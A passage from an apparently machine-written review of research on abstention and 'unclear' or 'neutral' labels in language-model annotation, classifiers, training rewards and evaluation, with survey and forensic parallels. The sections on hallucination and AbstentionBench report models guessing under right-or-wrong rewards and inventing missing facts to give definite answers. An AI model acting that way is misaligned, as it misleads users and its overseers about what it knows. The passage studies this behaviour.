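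The benchmark contains no undisputed questions, so Mistral's 88% could mean that the model is good at spotting disputes or that it calls nearly everything debatable.

Radharapu and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with the human votes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Judges that scored arguments separately came closer to the human votes than judges that compared them. But the calculation counts a tie as half a vote for each side, which favors judges that declare more ties on questions chosen for their even splits. If people split 60/40, always declaring a tie gives a divergence of 0.007, while always picking the more popular answer gives 0.24.

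The people who voted had no neutral option, so a 60/40 split doesn't show whether any of them would have called the question debatable or whether they were all sure of their answers but disagreed.

### "Hard to say" in legal opinions

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same third label and included items on which people agreed. Three annotators with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each. One question was whether the opinion interprets the law mainly by its text (A) or by its purpose (B). Option C was "Unknown/Hard to Say". Ten models answered the same questions.

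Every model chose C more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. The models also had trouble with the same questions as the annotators. Two annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether an opinion favours treating everyone the same or correcting for disadvantage, and a model agreed with an annotator 48% of the time. On the five questions where annotators agreed most, both figures were between 75% and 82%.

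These results are good evidence that a third label can follow human disagreement, but they don't show what the models were responding to. When three annotators each choose a different label, one of them must have chosen C, meaning they found the opinion unclear. The models may therefore have been responding to a lack of evidence rather than to a text that supports two readings. Items labeled A, A and B would be a better test, because no annotator chose C.

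Seven of the ten models also differed from individual annotators most often by choosing C when the annotator chose A or B. When the other three, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, differed from an annotator, they most often chose the opposite side. The instructions in the prompt were to choose C only if the evidence was missing, balanced or contradictory, and not merely because it was implicit.

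Zheng and colleagues describe most of the mismatches as mild, since a model that answers C has not given the opinion the opposite label. Their counting method also penalizes C because it compares each response with each annotator separately. If the annotators chose A, A and B, a model that answers A has one mismatch, while a model that answers C has three, the maximum, even though C could be a fair summary of the vote.

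A model can therefore choose C more often on disputed items than on undisputed ones and still choose it more often than the annotators do. In signal detection terms, such a model is somewhat sensitive to disagreement, but its threshold for choosing C is too low for this task.

### Side-taking posts labelled neutral

In other studies, the third label fell on items that experts considered clear. In *A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025), GPT-3.5 labelled posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, about the war between Russia and Ukraine as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. It gave the neutral label to most of the posts that experts read as taking a side, and most of the experts' corrections changed neutral to pro-Russian. Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B also labelled most posts neutral when given the same prompt.

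One post described a British man who left his wife and children for a Ukrainian refugee. GPT-3.5 labelled it neutral, while the experts saw it as part of an effort to stigmatise refugees. The prompt had defined neutral posts as ones that give factual updates without assigning blame, so "neutral" was a class and not a way to abstain. The label is reasonable under that definition if one goes only by what the post states, but the experts also considered how people use such stories.

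Rogers and Zhang suspect that safety training makes models reluctant to assign a side. They ranked the four open models by how often each had refused prompts that invited stereotypes, and ranking them by how often they used the neutral label gave the same order. But the differences in neutral labeling were small, and two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24. Safety training is a plausible cause, but testing it would require versions of the same model with different amounts of safety training.

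The experts corrected GPT-3.5's labels instead of labelling the posts from scratch, so the comparison can't show how often they would have disagreed with each other. Even so, a researcher who counted the models' labels would conclude that opinion on Weibo was mostly neutral, while the experts found it mostly pro-Russian.

### When people agree on "neutral"

Natural language inference also treats "neutral" as a separate class. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes how the creators of SNLI, a large dataset, asked people to write three sentences for each photo caption: one that was definitely true, one that was definitely false and one that might be true. The third sentence supplied the neutral pairs, and people can agree completely that such a sentence is neutral.

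Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, shows the difference between pairs that annotators agree are neutral and pairs on which they disagree. The table paraphrases three of its pairs.

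| Premise and hypothesis | Supports / neutral / contradicts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. She is listening to music. | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0.37 |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute. The person is falling to safety. | 50 / 50 / 0 | 1.00 |
| Jahangir's wife built this for her father, a Mughal prime minister. Jahangir was a Mughal prime minister. | 24 / 45 / 31 | 1.54 |

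"Neutral" is the most common label for both the first and last pairs. Nearly everyone agrees that headphones don't prove the woman is listening to music. In the last pair, the hypothesis is false if only one man held the office, but it could be true if both men held it at different times. A model that answers "neutral" to both pairs matches the most common label each time, but its answers don't show that people disagree about the last pair.

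Nie and colleagues also told annotators that if they felt uncertain, they should choose the category they thought best. A "neutral" vote was therefore supposed to be a judgment about the sentences, not a way to abstain.

Annotators split in much the same way when the labeling was repeated. A second group gave 100 new labels to each of 200 pairs from each source, and the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence described above) between their votes and the first group's was 0.06 to 0.07. The closest of nine models gave the three labels probabilities that were 0.22 from the annotators' votes on SNLI and 0.31 on MultiNLI. Giving all three labels equal probability would have been slightly closer on MultiNLI. These models are older and much smaller than current ones, but the result suggests that a model's probabilities shouldn't be read as a forecast of how people will vote.

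The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Models therefore get disputed pairs "wrong" more often, partly because the label counted as correct may have only a narrow majority.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, earlier used a sliding scale instead of three labels. About 50 people rated each of roughly 500 pairs from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true), with 0 for a hypothesis that might or might not be true. The researchers then tested whether one bell curve or several better described each pair's ratings, using ratings they had held back.

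One curve was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs, but 20% of pairs had a second group of ratings with more than a fifth of the weight. The average can misrepresent such a pair. If half the raters choose −40 and half choose 40, the average is 0, which means "neutral", although nobody gave that answer.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more when they saw more context. Raters judged a pair of words, a pair of sentences containing them, or a full paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort to read, so some of the increase may come from carelessness. But the ratings also split more clearly into separate groups with sentences and paragraphs than with single words, which random mistakes would not explain. A model that asks for more context on a disputed item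 may therefore not resolve the disagreement.

### A separate label for disagreement

Neutral verdicts and disagreement are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Nighojkar and colleagues point out that in ChaosNLI's two sources, "neutral" is the most common label on pairs with less than 80% agreement and the least common on pairs with full agreement. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), four people checked the labels of 50 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.65 on whether the premise supports the hypothesis and 0.62 on whether it contradicts it, but only 0.44 on whether the pair is neutral.

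Nighojkar and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding a fourth label. They trained five models on several versions of the task. One version put every pair with low agreement into a single "disagreement" class. The others split one of the three ordinary labels into a high-agreement and a low-agreement class. The models did worst with the single "disagreement" class, as measured by F1, which combines the share of a class's items that a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label.

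Nighojkar and colleagues conclude that a catch-all class is too mixed to learn. Such a class is also harder for a model, which has to detect low agreement across all three ordinary labels instead of one. The result is better evidence about how hard the class is to learn than about whether users need it.

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) identified ten reasons why annotators disagree. Some come from the sentences, as when people differ over whether a venue that holds 40,000 holds "many" people. Others come from the instructions, which may not specify whether two phrases refer to the same person or what time a sentence is about. Annotators' habits also matter, since many annotators overlook small details that the hypothesis adds.

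Jiang and de Marneffe compared a system that had a fourth label, "Complicated", with one that could give several of the ordinary labels at once. The second system recovered more of the readings people had chosen, and its output is more informative. In the venue example, three of the original five annotators thought the premise supported the claim that the venue doesn't hold many people, and two thought it contradicted the claim. A user who saw "Complicated" would know that the annotators disagreed, but would need both labels to know what they disagreed about.

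Earlier attempts to predict a catch-all class had mixed success. Jiang and de Marneffe cite an F1 of only 0.16 for "Complicated" in a sentiment study, and between 0.62 and 0.67 for "Disagreement" in CommitmentBank, a set of inference items.

The boundary of a disagreement class also depends on the rule researchers choose. Under one rule for CommitmentBank, an item counted as disagreement unless at least 80% of its ratings fell in the same range, so an item could count as disagreement even if 70% of the raters had chosen the exact midpoint. *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021) uses a looser rule, which moved 59 items out of the disagreement class, 48 of them to "neutral". A model that labeled those 48 items neutral would be wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

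### Disagreement between models

A researcher can also look for disputed items without a third label by giving several models a forced choice and seeing where their answers differ. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tried this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using two-way classification tasks from 14 political science studies and 100 texts from each. One task was to decide whether a text was about taxes. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled the texts independently, following the same written instructions.

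The researchers set aside one person's labels at a time. They called a text clear if the other two people agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, then measured how often the models matched the label they had set aside. In the seven studies with the most human agreement, the models matched it for about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

With only two labels, when two people disagree, the third person's label always decides the majority. The 66% is therefore how often the models matched the majority label on texts where the three people disagreed, compared with 50% for random guessing. It shows that the models' mismatches with people are concentrated on disputed texts, but not that a model can identify those texts.

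Disagreement between models does indicate where people disagree. Nakamura and colleagues measured it with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that choose label 1. It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the first seven studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where people were unanimous and 0.250 on texts that split them. In the other studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

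If two of the 13 models disagreed with the rest, the value would be 0.26, so many texts that split the people produced little or no disagreement among the models. Disagreement among the models is informative, but a researcher who reviewed only the texts that divided them would miss some that people disagree about.

Disagreement among the models also predicted disagreement among other people. The researchers recruited 165 crowd workers to label 20 texts from each study, half that had divided the models most and half that had divided them least. The workers' Gini impurity was 0.14 higher on the texts that had divided the models most. It was 0.10 higher on texts that had split the three researchers than on those they had labelled unanimously. This comparison favours the models because the selection left out texts that had moderately divided them.

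Unlike a third label, this method doesn't depend on how a model interprets "unclear" or how much doubt leads it to use that label. The number of dissenting models also measures the degree of disagreement, which a single label does not. But running many models costs more, and models that share a bias will agree because of that bias. Rogers and Zhang's models all leaned towards "neutral" on posts that experts read as taking a side, and their agreement would have made that result look reliable.

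A weak model may also disagree with the others because it can't follow the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other. To compare the two signals directly, researchers could give the same models the same texts with and without an "unclear" option, then check whether the models' use of that option predicts disagreement among people better than the models' disagreement with each other under forced choice.

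Some disagreement disappears when the instructions improve. For one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, though two small ones did worse with the longer instructions. Under the original instructions, an "unclear" label would have been reasonable for many of these texts because the task was badly defined, and the remedy was to rewrite the rules rather than send each text to a reviewer.

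## What training and rewards do to the third label

Most of the experiments so far gave an already trained model a third label. A developer can also build abstention into a system in two main ways. One is to leave the model unchanged, attach a confidence score to each answer and withhold answers that score below a threshold. The other is to train the model to output the third label itself. The developer can move a threshold at any time, but training determines how often the model uses a trained label. Training is worth that loss of control only if the trained label identifies likely errors better than the confidence score does.

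### An extra output in ordinary classifiers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, gave an image classifier with m classes one more output, for abstention, and trained it as if it were betting on a horse race. The gambler has one unit of money, divides it among the horses and may keep some in reserve. A stake on the winner pays back o times its value, the other stakes are lost, and the reserve stays as it is. If the true class is y, the gambler ends up with

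o × b(y) + b(0),

where b(y) is the output for the true class and b(0) is the output for abstention. Training maximises the average logarithm of this amount.

With two classes and a payoff o below 2, the gambler should stake (op − 1)/(o − 1) of the money on the likelier class if its probability p is above 1/o, and otherwise keep everything. With o at 1.6, the cutoff is 62.5%. A gambler who is 90% sure keeps 27% of the money, one who is 70% sure keeps 80%, and one who is 60% sure keeps it all. The developer then sets a threshold on the amount kept.

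In this ideal case, the reserve depends only on p. It ranks items above the cutoff exactly as p would and gives all items below it the same value. The reserve therefore adds no information to the class probabilities. It can help only if a real network learns it more accurately than it learns the probabilities, or if the unusual training improves the classifier.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) points out that o stays fixed during training, so nothing steers abstention towards the harder examples. A later method, self-adaptive training, gradually mixes each true label with the network's predictions. If the network keeps giving an item's true label a low probability, the training target for that item shifts towards abstention.

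*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes another early design, SelectiveNet, in which one output predicts the class and a separate output gives a score from 0 to 1 for whether to answer. Training weights each item's loss by that score. If three items have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0 and scores of 1, 1 and 0.1, the weighted average loss is 0.38 instead of 0.87. The network could reduce this loss by giving nearly every item a low score, so training adds a penalty when the average score falls below a target coverage. A third output has to classify every item, which stops the shared part of the network from learning only the easy ones.

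In 2023, another group of researchers tested what these methods had improved. They kept the specially trained networks but ignored the abstention outputs and ranked the items by the ordinary class scores. This gave better results at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, without extra computation. The gains had come from a better classifier, and the learned abstention signal was worse than the classifier's own scores. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* also describes an argument that the extra class can make a network overfit the examples that are easiest to classify.

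### When the training data says "uncertain"

Sometimes the third label is already in the data. In CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from 2019, a program labeled each condition in radiologists' reports as present, absent or uncertain. The CheXpert paper compared several ways of training on the uncertain cases. For a partly collapsed lung, counting "uncertain" as "present" worked best, probably because radiologists who write "possible" usually think the condition is there. For an enlarged heart, keeping "uncertain" as a third class worked best, because many of the hearts labeled uncertain were only slightly enlarged.

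A system can also combine a neutral class with a confidence threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) does this for scientific claims. A language model splits a claim into conditions that must hold, and a second model compares each condition with the evidence. The system labels the claim refuted if the evidence contradicts any condition, and confirmed if it supports all the critical ones. Otherwise, the label is usually "not enough information". The system then releases the label, including "not enough information", only if its confidence meets the threshold. With six language models and two datasets, the threshold reduced errors far more than the choice of model did.

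However, their confidence score tends to make the system abstain when "not enough information" is clearly the correct label. The score is the largest gap between the support and contradiction scores on any critical condition. If none of the evidence bears on the claim, both scores are low, so the gap is small and tends to fall below the threshold for giving a label.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

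Developers often train and compare language models with scores that give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this teaches models to guess. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so abstaining is never the best choice, however small p is. On a two-way question, a blind guess scores half a point on average. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore score below an otherwise identical model that guesses.

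Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth used a ten-point scale and could give "I don't know" some credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing an invented fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

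The proposed remedy, mentioned earlier, is to state a threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for an error. To see where that charge comes from, suppose that a wrong answer loses w points. Answering then earns

p − w(1 − p)

on average. This equals 0, the score for abstaining, when w = p/(1 − p). To make a model indifferent at a confidence of t, the penalty must therefore be

w = t/(1 − t).

Answering has the higher expected score when the model's confidence is above t, and abstaining does when it is below. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty w is 9. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints 2 instead of 3 for 75%, but a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.) This is equivalent to Chow's rule with c equal to 1 − t, because an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer, an error scores 1 + w less, and the ratio of the two differences is 1 − t. Abstaining on a two-way choice can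 raise the expected score only when c is below 0.5, so the penalty has to exceed 1.

Some national exams already state their penalties in the instructions. If benchmarks did the same, one model could be best at every threshold, and developers wouldn't have to agree on a single fair penalty.

Training might not lead a model to the best strategy under a given score. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* In an early phase, they trained two versions of each of three models, one with a right-or-wrong reward and one with a reward that penalized errors. They then scored both versions with a penalty for errors, on a scale where always abstaining earns 0. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-14B scored +0.03 after training with the penalty and about −0.13 after training without it. The gap was 0.13 for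 one of the smaller models and 0.34 for the other. Models can be expected to do better on the score they were trained for, but the size of the gap shows how much guessing can remain after training with a right-or-wrong reward.

Benchmarks that penalize errors can also change how good models look. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a 2025 index with an error penalty of 1, on which only 3 of 36 models scored above zero. The other 33 therefore gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Ravikumar also notes that a leaderboard mainly affects which models companies release. It shapes training only when developers also train on the benchmark.

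### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

If rewarding right answers discourages abstention, models trained heavily this way should abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One example is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Other questions rest on a false premise, call for an opinion, or concern something that nobody knows or that has changed since the model's training. The researchers also created questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. Since abstaining is the correct response to all of these, the benchmark tests whether models detect a fault in the question more than whether they are uncertain about their own knowledge.

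The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly 0% on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

Comparing two reasoning models with the models they were built on isolates the effect of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek R1 Distill was built on Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 on Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less than the originals. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. When s1.1 could reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell.

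Models often wrote in their reasoning that something was unclear, then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. Their reasoning therefore contained some of the information they needed to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of Tülu 3 that its developers published at successive stages of training. Training on example conversations and people's preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing background. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the stage closest to right-or-wrong scoring, then reduced abstention. Ravikumar describes a related result in which training on mathematics problems made models more likely to try to use software tools they didn't have, although the training included no tools.

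These results fit the incentive argument, but they don't prove that the reward is the cause. Reasoning training also supplies thousands of problems that all have answers, and a model may learn from them to treat every question as answerable. The 24% is an average over only two pairs of models. The researchers cut the reasoning off after about 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer, and the model that judged the responses agreed with people 88% of the time.

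Adding standing instructions that described when to abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model, with little increase in needless abstention. Part of the problem was therefore that the models' threshold for abstaining was too high. *AbstentionBench* tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1, so its figures may not hold for current ones. Still, the low scores in *AgentAbstain*, described earlier, suggest that the problem persisted in 2026.

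Training can also push the other way. As Ling and colleagues found on solvable logic problems, instruction tuning made small models abstain more.

### Training a language model to say "I don't know"

Developers have tried to correct the incentive by rewarding abstention directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared three such methods with an external threshold. R-Tuning finds questions that a model can't answer and trains it to respond "I don't know" to them. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. UCPO is similar but adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The researchers tested each method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions.

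Each trained model has a single abstention rate, so Zhang and colleagues set the outside threshold to answer the same share of questions. They then split the error rate among the answers into parts:

error rate = e/v − A − D(1 − v)/v.

Here v is the coverage and e is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, as a share of the answered questions. D is the share of abstentions that replaced errors. For System B in the earlier example, e is 0.2, v is 0.6, A is 0 because its answers didn't change, and D is 14/40. The formula gives 0.33 − 0 − 0.23, or 10%, which matches B's 6 errors in 60 answers.

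A threshold on the average probability of the words in the answer had a D of 59%, against 84% for TruthRL. Semantic entropy is measured by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same and calculating how spread out the groups are. It reached 85%, so using it to choose which questions to leave unanswered worked as well as training the model to do so. TruthRL's remaining advantage was an average A of 5%. It had learned to answer better, as the image classifiers had.

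If so, a developer could train a model only for accuracy and add the threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers at equal coverage, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Abstention method | Trained to abstain | Original model + probe | Accuracy-trained model + probe |
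|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

A threshold on the original model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Against TruthRL, the accuracy-trained model with a probe won 17 of 27 comparisons and led by an average of 1.5 points. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. Overall, the two approaches seem about equal on errors, but the threshold is easier to adjust.

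Accuracy training sometimes damaged the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, but a probe fitted after training still worked about as well as before. This complements the *AbstentionBench* result, since a model that rarely says "I don't know" after training may still contain usable information about its likely errors that an outside score can recover.

The difference in control over coverage, the share of questions answered, was large. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining: +0.5, 0 and −0.5. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for an error, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above 75%, 50% and 25% respectively, so the three versions should have had very different coverage. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 points. In the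 ninth, Llama on questions about obscure facts, it fell from 46% to 38% as the reward for abstaining decreased, when it should have risen.

Terven and colleagues suggest one reason. In their training, the model writes eight responses to a question, and the method reinforces those that score above the average of the others. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, where t is the threshold. This is the penalty rule above on a different scale. Suppose three responses are right, five are wrong and none is an abstention. At a threshold of 65%, the scores are 0.35 and −0.65, and at 85% they are 0.15 and −0.85. The gap is 1 point in both cases, so the model learns the same thing. The threshold changes what the model learns only when the eight responses include both abstentions and answers.

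They trained four versions of Qwen3-14B this way, three times each, and compared them with a checker, a separately trained copy of the model that estimates whether a proposed answer to a question is right. The table shows results for 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the four versions had not been trained on.

| System | Answered | Wrong among answered | Average score |
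|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Original model + calibrated threshold | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Original model + learned checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but each version's results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues couldn't tell which training choices helped. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by about 2 points, equally in the version whose reward followed the threshold and in one whose reward ignored it.

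With the learned checker, the system answered more questions and made fewer mistakes than with the calibrated threshold. Training for abstention improved the choice of which questions to answer here, although it was applied to a separate checker and not to the model that answers. The extra examples alone don't explain the gain, since using them to readjust the original confidence score changed almost nothing.

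The checker's advantage didn't fully carry over to NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. It still beat the calibrated threshold there, but scored −0.012, slightly worse than never answering. At the 85% threshold, 34% of its answers were wrong, although no more than 15% should have been. Strict grading explains some of this. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from a chatbot found that 40 the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting them raised the score on NQ-Open to −0.004.

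### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Stating a penalty in the prompt is easier than training, but it works only if models act on it. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained too much for the threshold it was given, whereas Terven and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, without further training, answered far too often. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the stated payoffs. In the first prompt, they asked for a confidence rating, listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and added five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". After each abstention, they used a second prompt to ask for a best guess.

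Without any payoffs, models that were allowed to say "I don't know" when uncertain differed widely in how often they answered. On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%.

The full prompt offered +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 70%. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 65% of those right. On the questions it left blank, its best guesses were right only about 20% of the time. It abstained mostly where it would have been wrong, but not often enough, since its answers should have been at least 70% right. Gemini came close, at 68%, and Llama got 49%.

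Overconfidence could explain these shortfalls, because a model that wrongly assigns its answer an 80% chance of being correct is following the rule when it answers. But overconfidence can't explain the results Zong and colleagues got when they gave GPT-5 mini extreme payoffs, in runs without the five principles.

| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Answer only if p is above | Would-be errors left blank | Would-be right answers left blank |
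|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 78% | 32% |

Increasing the error penalty a hundredfold had no visible effect on GPT-5 mini, which is a problem for the proposal to print the penalty, t/(1 − t), in benchmarks. A reward for abstaining, with the same break-even point, might work better, because the model did respond to a reward. However, it didn't calculate the break-even point. With 40 points for every abstention and at most 1 for an answer, it should never have answered, yet it still gave two-thirds of the answers it would have got right.

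The general principles had a clearer effect than the error penalty. Adding them to the standard payoffs lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 68% to 56% and the share of wrong answers from 42% to 36%. Leaving out the request for a confidence rating cut coverage to 25%, mostly because the model withheld answers it would have got right.

Zong and colleagues also compared letting the model choose when to abstain with applying a threshold to its stated confidence, at equal coverage. For GPT-5 mini, the threshold gave fewer wrong answers, 32% against 36%. For Gemini, the two were nearly equal, at 33% with the threshold and 32% with the model's choice. For Llama, the model's choice gave fewer wrong answers, 52% against 57%. The paper reports that letting the model choose improved the quality of abstention by 28.7%, measured as the share of would-be errors left blank minus the share of would-be right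 answers left blank. That figure averages a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini, a gain of 16% for Gemini and a gain of 78% for Llama, the oldest and least accurate of the three.

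## What people and animals do with a third option

Long before anyone tested language models, survey researchers, forensic scientists and animal psychologists asked whether a third option reveals uncertainty or only changes the errors. Some randomly assigned people to answer a question with or without the option. Others designed tasks in which an uncertain subject should behave differently from one that has only learned a middle category.

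### "Don't know" and middle options in surveys

In a split-ballot experiment, random halves of a sample answer the same question with different options. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described many such experiments in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. Offering "no opinion" typically raised the share of people who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. Offering a middle position typically raised its share by 10 to 20 points, and it drew people from both sides, so the balance between them changed little.

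Schuman and Presser also asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill that hardly anyone knew about. Roughly 30% of people gave an opinion when the question didn't mention "no opinion", and roughly 10% did when it offered that option. In this case the option removed mostly answers from people who didn't know the bill, although some uninformed answers remained.

In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues questioned the value of a "no opinion" option, using nine experiments in three household surveys. They suspected that people used it to avoid working out what they think. People chose it more often if they had less education, put little effort into the survey or reached the question late. If the option had removed mainly random answers, the remaining answers should have been more consistent over time and more responsive to changes in the question. Krosnick and colleagues found neither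 improvement, and many survey organisations now leave the option out.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans in an online panel whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip questions, and a random half could also answer "don't know". People without the "don't know" option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions, while people with it gave no opinion on 2,868, or 15%. Letting people skip questions was therefore a poor substitute for showing them a third option.

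When offered the option, 38.5% of respondents answered "don't know" about the estate tax, compared with 20% for a cut in capital gains tax and between about 6% and 13% for the other policies. This made "don't know" the most common response on the estate tax, which a majority wanted to abolish when the option wasn't offered.

People who had the option and still took a side were more confident in their answers, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Apparently, the less certain people had chosen the option. Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared GPT-4o's confidence with its abstentions. But people with weak opinions may also be the most inclined to save effort, so this result doesn't rule out satisficing.

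Among people who took a side, the option moved the average balance of opinion by only 1 point, which chance could explain. That fits Krosnick and colleagues' view. But Elkjær and Wlezien found larger shifts among the 18% of people who had answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. The option moved this group's opinion away from an even split by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax. All three shifts were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one significant result across eight tests. People who knew more about politics hardly changed on these three issues.

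Random guessing would produce this pattern. If a share g of people guess and the rest support a policy at rate s, the observed support is

(1 − g)s + g/2.

Among the least informed people who took a side on the estate tax, 39% wanted to keep it when "don't know" was available, compared with almost half when "don't know" wasn't. If 60% of the group were guessing, the formula would give 46%. For it to give 49%, about 91% would have to be guessing. Chance may have enlarged the shift, or people without a firm opinion may have leaned towards keeping the tax instead of choosing at random. Elkjær and Wlezien allow for the second possibility, since people can build an answer from whatever considerations come to mind.

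They also asked three of the questions again with the options switched, so that people who had been able to say "don't know" now had to choose. The results were similar. One participant wrote to complain that the second answer on the estate tax was "forced and therefore invalid".

People can choose a middle option to mean either "I am neutral" or "I have no opinion". A split-ballot experiment shows how many people choose it but not which of these they mean, so *Middle alternatives revisited* used a follow-up question to ask people who had chosen "neither/nor" what they had meant. The vast majority had no opinion and had used the midpoint to avoid admitting it. People who were more interested in the subject did this more often, which is hard to explain as laziness. A survey that counts every midpoint answer as neutral can overstate how many people hold moderate views.

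### "Inconclusive" in firearms examinations

Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. They can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. Here every comparison has a true answer, but the marks may be too poor to show it.

Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, tested 218 examiners with cartridge cases from 25 new pistols of one model. Each examiner compared 15 questioned cases with known cases. Five questioned cases came from the same gun as the known ones, and ten from a different gun.

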